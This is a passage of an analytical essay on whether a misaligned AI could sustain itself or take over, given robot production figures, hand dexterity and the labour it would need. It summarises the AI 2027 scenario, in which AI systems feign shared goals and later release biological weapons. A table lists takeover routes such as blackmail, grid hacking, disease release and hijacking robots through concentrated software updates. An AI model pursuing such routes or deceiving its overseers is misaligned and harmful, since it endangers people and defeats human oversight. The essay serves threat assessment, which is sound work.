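They also seem to have different values of T in mind. If T is 30 million, 99% automation would leave 300,000 workers, far fewer than Lee's guess of tens of millions. But if an AI needed the whole world economy, T would be the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion, and 99% automation would leave 36 million. So part of their disagreement is about how much of the economy an AI could do without, which researchers could study without waiting for better robots.

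The formula also ignores geography, the basis of Lee's point about scattered mines and cables. Keeping one person at a site day and night takes about four people working 40 hours a week. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, has listed about 35,000 power stations worldwide, so staffing them all this way would take nearly 150,000 people. Three thousand people could staff only about 700 sites. An AI could use fewer sites, or send travelling crews as the owners of wind and solar farms do, but it would find it hard to get the number down to Cotra's thousands while its supply chain was spread across dozens of countries.

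How easily the AI could replace people who refused also matters. For example, 300,000 workers who only follow instructions through an earpiece might have less leverage than 3,000 engineers whose skills nobody else has.

### The robots of late 2026

Most working robots are arms that stand in one place in a factory and repeat a narrow task. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. If the number in use kept growing by 9% a year, it would double about every eight years. The 5 million figure is an estimate based on the assumption that each robot works for 12 years.

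The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea had the highest ratio, at 1,066, which still means about nine employees per robot.

Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Estimates for 2025 differ because researchers count different things. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and Omdia estimated about 13,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gave a figure of 7,000, but this includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for commercial work.

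Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total to over 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000.

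Few of these robots do work that an AI's supply chain would need. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids over the same period and put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms probably define their categories differently, since "commercial" could include a robot that greets visitors in a shop.

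Later evidence fits the lower figure better. IT之家 reported that parks, shops and public places accounted for most of the third quarter's growth, and that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. One theme park operator in China expects to have about 1,000 humanoids made by AgiBot by the end of the year. By contrast, Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Reuters that carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, The Business Times, 2026).

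Manufacturers' forecasts deserve some scepticism. In July AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures show only about 14,000 AgiBot humanoids for the first nine months of the year.

### Price, working life and unaided work

Humanoids are already fairly cheap. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. AgiBot took in about $294 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 robots, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That works out to about $30,000 per robot, although some of the money may have come from rentals and parts.

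AI Frontiers calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of somebody who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reported that UBTech's founder described humanoids in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans". A robot that worked at half speed and spent half its time charging or under repair would take nearly six months to pay for itself.

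The robot would also have to last that long. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how long a humanoid lasts in daily work. If a robot wore out after a week, as in Lee's example, and nobody could repair it, it would earn only about $5,000, even under AI Frontiers' assumptions.

A few robots have reportedly worked without help. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) described a humanoid at the Chinese battery maker CATL that fits connectors with over 99% accuracy and has completely replaced manual work on that task. It also reported a claim by the American company Figure AI that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. Both tasks are repetitive and take place where the company controls the surroundings. Even 99% accuracy may leave a lot for people to do, since a robot that fitted one connector a minute would make about five mistakes in an eight-hour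 shift, and a person or another machine would have to correct them.

New tasks also take time to set up. AgiBot told the Shanghai government that its first factory workstation took about four months to get running, while copies of it took one to two weeks. If this is typical, robots could spread quickly through similar factories but slowly through the last 1% of the work in an AI's supply chain, which probably consists mostly of many different jobs.

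### Hands or software

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, which she believes was also true of driverless cars. Lee blames the robots' bodies as well as their software. Hands matter most, because a robot that can walk but can't handle a cable or a valve can't replace a repair worker.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the strongest case that robot hands fall short. Researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects for more than 65 years, but the most common robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

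Brooks also thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla rely heavily on videos of people's hands, which show movement but not how hard a person is pressing or when an object begins to slip. Fortune (2025) reported that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone. When people steer a robot to produce training data, they can feel little or nothing of what it touches. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates that robots trained in this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel.

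Supporters of this training point out that computers learned to recognise speech and write fluent text from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that those successes relied on engineers who already knew how to capture the right signal. For example, speech recognition drew on decades of telephone engineering that had identified which parts of a sound people need to understand words. Nobody has done comparable work on touch, so he does not expect more video to solve the problem.

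Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes warehouse robots on wheels, but sixty years of disappointing robot hands still support his view. Critics reply that a robot might not need human touch, just as driverless cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for having worse vision than people. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink now sells a hand that it describes as the first with touch sensors over its whole surface. If the hand works well, it could supply some of the data Brooks says is missing, but the company's announcement doesn't show that robots have learned much from it. Lee himself suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

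One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its software or its hands is to have a skilled person control it remotely. If the person can do a job through the robot's hands and the software cannot, the software is the obstacle. If neither can, the hands are at least part of the problem. The International Federation of Robotics reports that many uses of humanoids still require teleoperation, which suggests that software is the obstacle in those jobs. That finding is weak evidence about harder jobs, such as splicing a damaged cable, that companies have not yet given to humanoids.

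The takeover threshold could fall more suddenly if the obstacle is software rather than hardware such as hands. Factories would have to make better hands and people would have to buy them, so the threshold would fall over years. But one better model could make every existing robot much more useful within days. A misaligned AI might write that model, so a large fleet of apparently useless robots could be more dangerous than it looked.

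### Ten years of doubling

In the debate, Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate robot production once it was doubling every year. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output each year. They would make 5.1 million in the tenth year and 10.2 million over the ten years. If each robot lasts one year, only about 5 million would still be working at the end of the tenth year.

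The figure of 10,000 robots is out of date, since manufacturers are on course to ship about 54,000 in 2026. The table shows how much the result changes with the new starting figure and with the growth rate.

| Robots made in the first year | Growth each year | Ten-year total | Working at the end if each lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10.2 million | 5.1 million |
| 54,000 | 100% | 55 million | 28 million |
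| 54,000 | 70% | 15 million | 6.4 million |
| 54,000 | 30% | 2.3 million | 570,000 |

With 2026 as the first year, doubling would produce 28 million working robots by the end of 2035. That is close to the 30 million people in the formula, but robots that worked half as fast as people would replace only about half as many, unless they worked longer hours. They would also have to be in the right places, since humanoids in a theme park would not help run a power grid.

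When production doubles every year, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, so about half would still be working even if each lasted only a year. If each lasted three years, seven-eighths would still be working. But if each lasted only a week, as in Lee's example, about half a million would be working at the end of ten years instead of 28 million. Lee's objection about durability is therefore very strong if robots last weeks but fairly weak if they last years.

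Growth is harder to judge. Humanoid shipments more than tripled in 2026, but many of the buyers were research institutions and entertainment companies, which will not need tens of millions of robots. Forecasters expect growth to slow. Bank of America estimates 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which is growth of about 91% a year. Smart Analytics Global estimates 60,000 and 500,000, or about 70% a year. Meeting either forecast would require factories to start buying humanoids in large numbers for ordinary work.

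Materials would probably not be the main limit. Carmakers build around 90 million vehicles a year, and humanoids use similar parts, such as motors, batteries and sensors, according to AI Frontiers. Making 28 million robots of 60 kilograms each would take about 1% of the material, by weight, that goes into those vehicles. Precision gears and rare-earth magnets could still run short, because robots need a lot of both for their size.

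### Robots that build robots

These figures all assume that people build the robots. Production could grow faster if robots built the factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages.

1. AI directs human workers. Because it knows the best way to do each job and can explain it step by step, they become much more productive. Davidson and Hadshar think physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
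2. Robots replace the human workers. Automated factories then make the parts for more robots and more factories, and with today's physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Machines at the scale of molecules replace ordinary robots and factories, and copy themselves within days or weeks.

Their tenfold figure relies partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. In the online discussion of the paper, the researcher David Manheim argued that this gap could be much larger than they assumed, so AI-directed labour might achieve more. But a worker's output also depends on machines and materials, so even the best welder is limited by the supply of steel.

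In the first stage, people would still do the physical work, so this stage alone would not reduce H. But workers would be easier to replace, because an AI that could talk a newcomer through a repair would no longer depend on the few people who knew how to do it. A strike like the one by electricity workers in Northern Ireland in 1974 would then have much less force.

The second stage is harder to believe at the speed Davidson and Hadshar suggest. If building a factory took no time, an economy could double every year as long as each factory made equipment worth about 70% of its own value a year. If building took two years, as it did for the chip factory in Kumamoto, each factory would have to make equipment worth nearly three times its own value a year for the economy to grow as fast. Automated construction crews might work much faster, but the doubling time depends heavily on how much faster.

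For the last stage, they compare machines with living things, some of which copy themselves in days. One reader objected that this shows only what evolution has produced, and that a superintelligence might design something faster. However, bacteria multiply quickly only when they have plenty of food, and a machine that had to extract its own materials from rock would probably be slower. Like Yudkowsky's molecular machines, this stage also depends on technology that nobody has invented.

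In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether one country could use this kind of growth to outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage. China produced around 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to MERICS. A misaligned AI that gained influence over the leading country's government would therefore get robots much more easily than one that had to build them in secret.

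*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes this sort of path. AI systems become superhuman at research during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China race each other, and their governments let AI systems run special economic zones and design robots and factories there. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The AI systems pretend to share human goals and then pretend to negotiate a peace treaty between the two countries. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AI systems release biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

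Lee's objections about permits and suspicious workers are much weaker here, because governments want the factories and robots do a growing share of the work. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), China already has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, and nobody had to deceive them into building robots. The scenario's speed is less plausible. It has America producing 100,000 robots a month in 2028, a rate of 1.2 million a year, which is what Bank of America expects for the whole world in 2030. That might be possible with wartime urgency and AI designs that work almost immediately.

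### AI production supremacy

On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage beyond self-sufficiency that she calls "AI production supremacy". She defines three milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people suddenly stopped working in it.

- **Adequacy**: output would fall a great deal, but machines could keep producing something.
- **Parity**: removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people.
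- **Supremacy**: output would rise, because the people are only getting in the way.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. She estimates that harvests would fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without people. The formula at the start of this section does not account for this, since machines may do 99% of the work and still produce nothing without the last 1%. In chess, by contrast, computers reached supremacy some time ago, and a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

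AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, factories and power stations. Adequacy in AI production would roughly mean self-sufficiency. An AI that only wanted to survive without people could stop at adequacy and rebuild slowly. It would need parity only if it also had to compete with industries that people still ran.

Cotra expects AI research to reach these milestones first. She thinks it is already close to adequacy, might take a couple more years to reach parity, and could reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from much less data. After that, she expects the main job to be making enough robots and other machines and deploying AI widely enough. Brooks would dispute this step, because robots would still need hands with a sense of touch, even if their software learned quickly.

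Cotra also expects every country to rely on an automated military at the supremacy stage. She argues that systems able to run every part of AI production would be better than people at almost any physical goal with a clear result, including blowing something up. Her point about ability is persuasive, but a government could still keep human officers in charge of weapons and accept somewhat worse performance. Whether it would do so while its rivals did not is a political question that can't be settled with production figures. AI systems might be able to take over long before this stage, since armies already have drones and missiles.

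### Which routes depend on robots

| Route | Does it depend on the number of robots? | What matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, deceiving or blackmailing people | No | Money, secrecy and people's willingness |
| Striking a deal with a ruler | Hardly | What the AI can offer, and whether the ruler trusts it |
| Hacking power grids or computer networks | No | Existing automation and its defences |
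| Releasing a disease with a few helpers | Not for the attack, but yes for surviving afterwards | Laboratory skill and secrecy |
| Hijacking robots | Yes | Where the robots are, and how many share one flaw |
| Turning an automated army against people | Yes, but on weapons more than humanoids | How many human officers and soldiers remain |
| Ruling through human workers | Partly, since robots reduce the number of workers needed | Control of records, pay and communications |
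| Surviving without people | Yes, more than any other | Repairs, power and replacement chips |

An AI could therefore become capable of seizing control while robots were still rare. More robots would mainly help it keep control and survive. They would also make some plans more attractive, since an AI would have less reason to avoid releasing a deadly disease once robots could do repairs in place of people.

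How many companies make the robots also matters for hijacking. IT之家 reported that AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 55% of the humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and the top five manufacturers 85%. An intruder who gained control of AgiBot's and Unitree's software updates might reach more than half of the new robots. A fleet twice the present size could be harder to hijack if it came from fifty manufacturers with separate systems.

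### Signs to watch

Lee and Cotra agreed on most of what to watch, including the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands. Lee would pay most attention to humanoids. If robotics improved quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential, because specialised robots usually need somebody to carry parts or make repairs. Cotra would count any kind of automation that spread through the AI supply chain.

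| Measure | Latest figure | What would suggest a falling threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | About 54,000 in 2026 at the present rate | Output keeps doubling after demand from research and entertainment levels off |
| Share in factories and warehouses | About 18% in the first half of 2026 | More than half, with repeat orders |
| Speed at factory work | About half that of a person | Equal speed across many different tasks |
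| Time without human help | About 200 hours, by Figure AI's own account | Months, confirmed by customers |
| Working life | No reliable public figure | Several years of daily use |
| Time to set up a new kind of task | About four months at AgiBot's first workstation | Days, without engineers on site |
| People needed to sustain AI | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A proper count that falls each year |

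No widely accepted test measures how well robots use their hands. Holson has proposed fifteen tasks for robots that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. A robot that could do all fifteen in an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence against Brooks's view. Higher sales would not be strong evidence, since a company can sell thousands of robots that only wave and dance.

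The most useful figure would be the number of people needed to sustain AI, and companies could start measuring it. The owner of a chip factory, data centre or power station could record how long it runs before someone has to touch anything, and what that person has to do. If those periods grew from hours to months across most of the supply chain, the number of people an AI needed would be falling towards Cotra's figure of thousands, even with very few humanoid robots.
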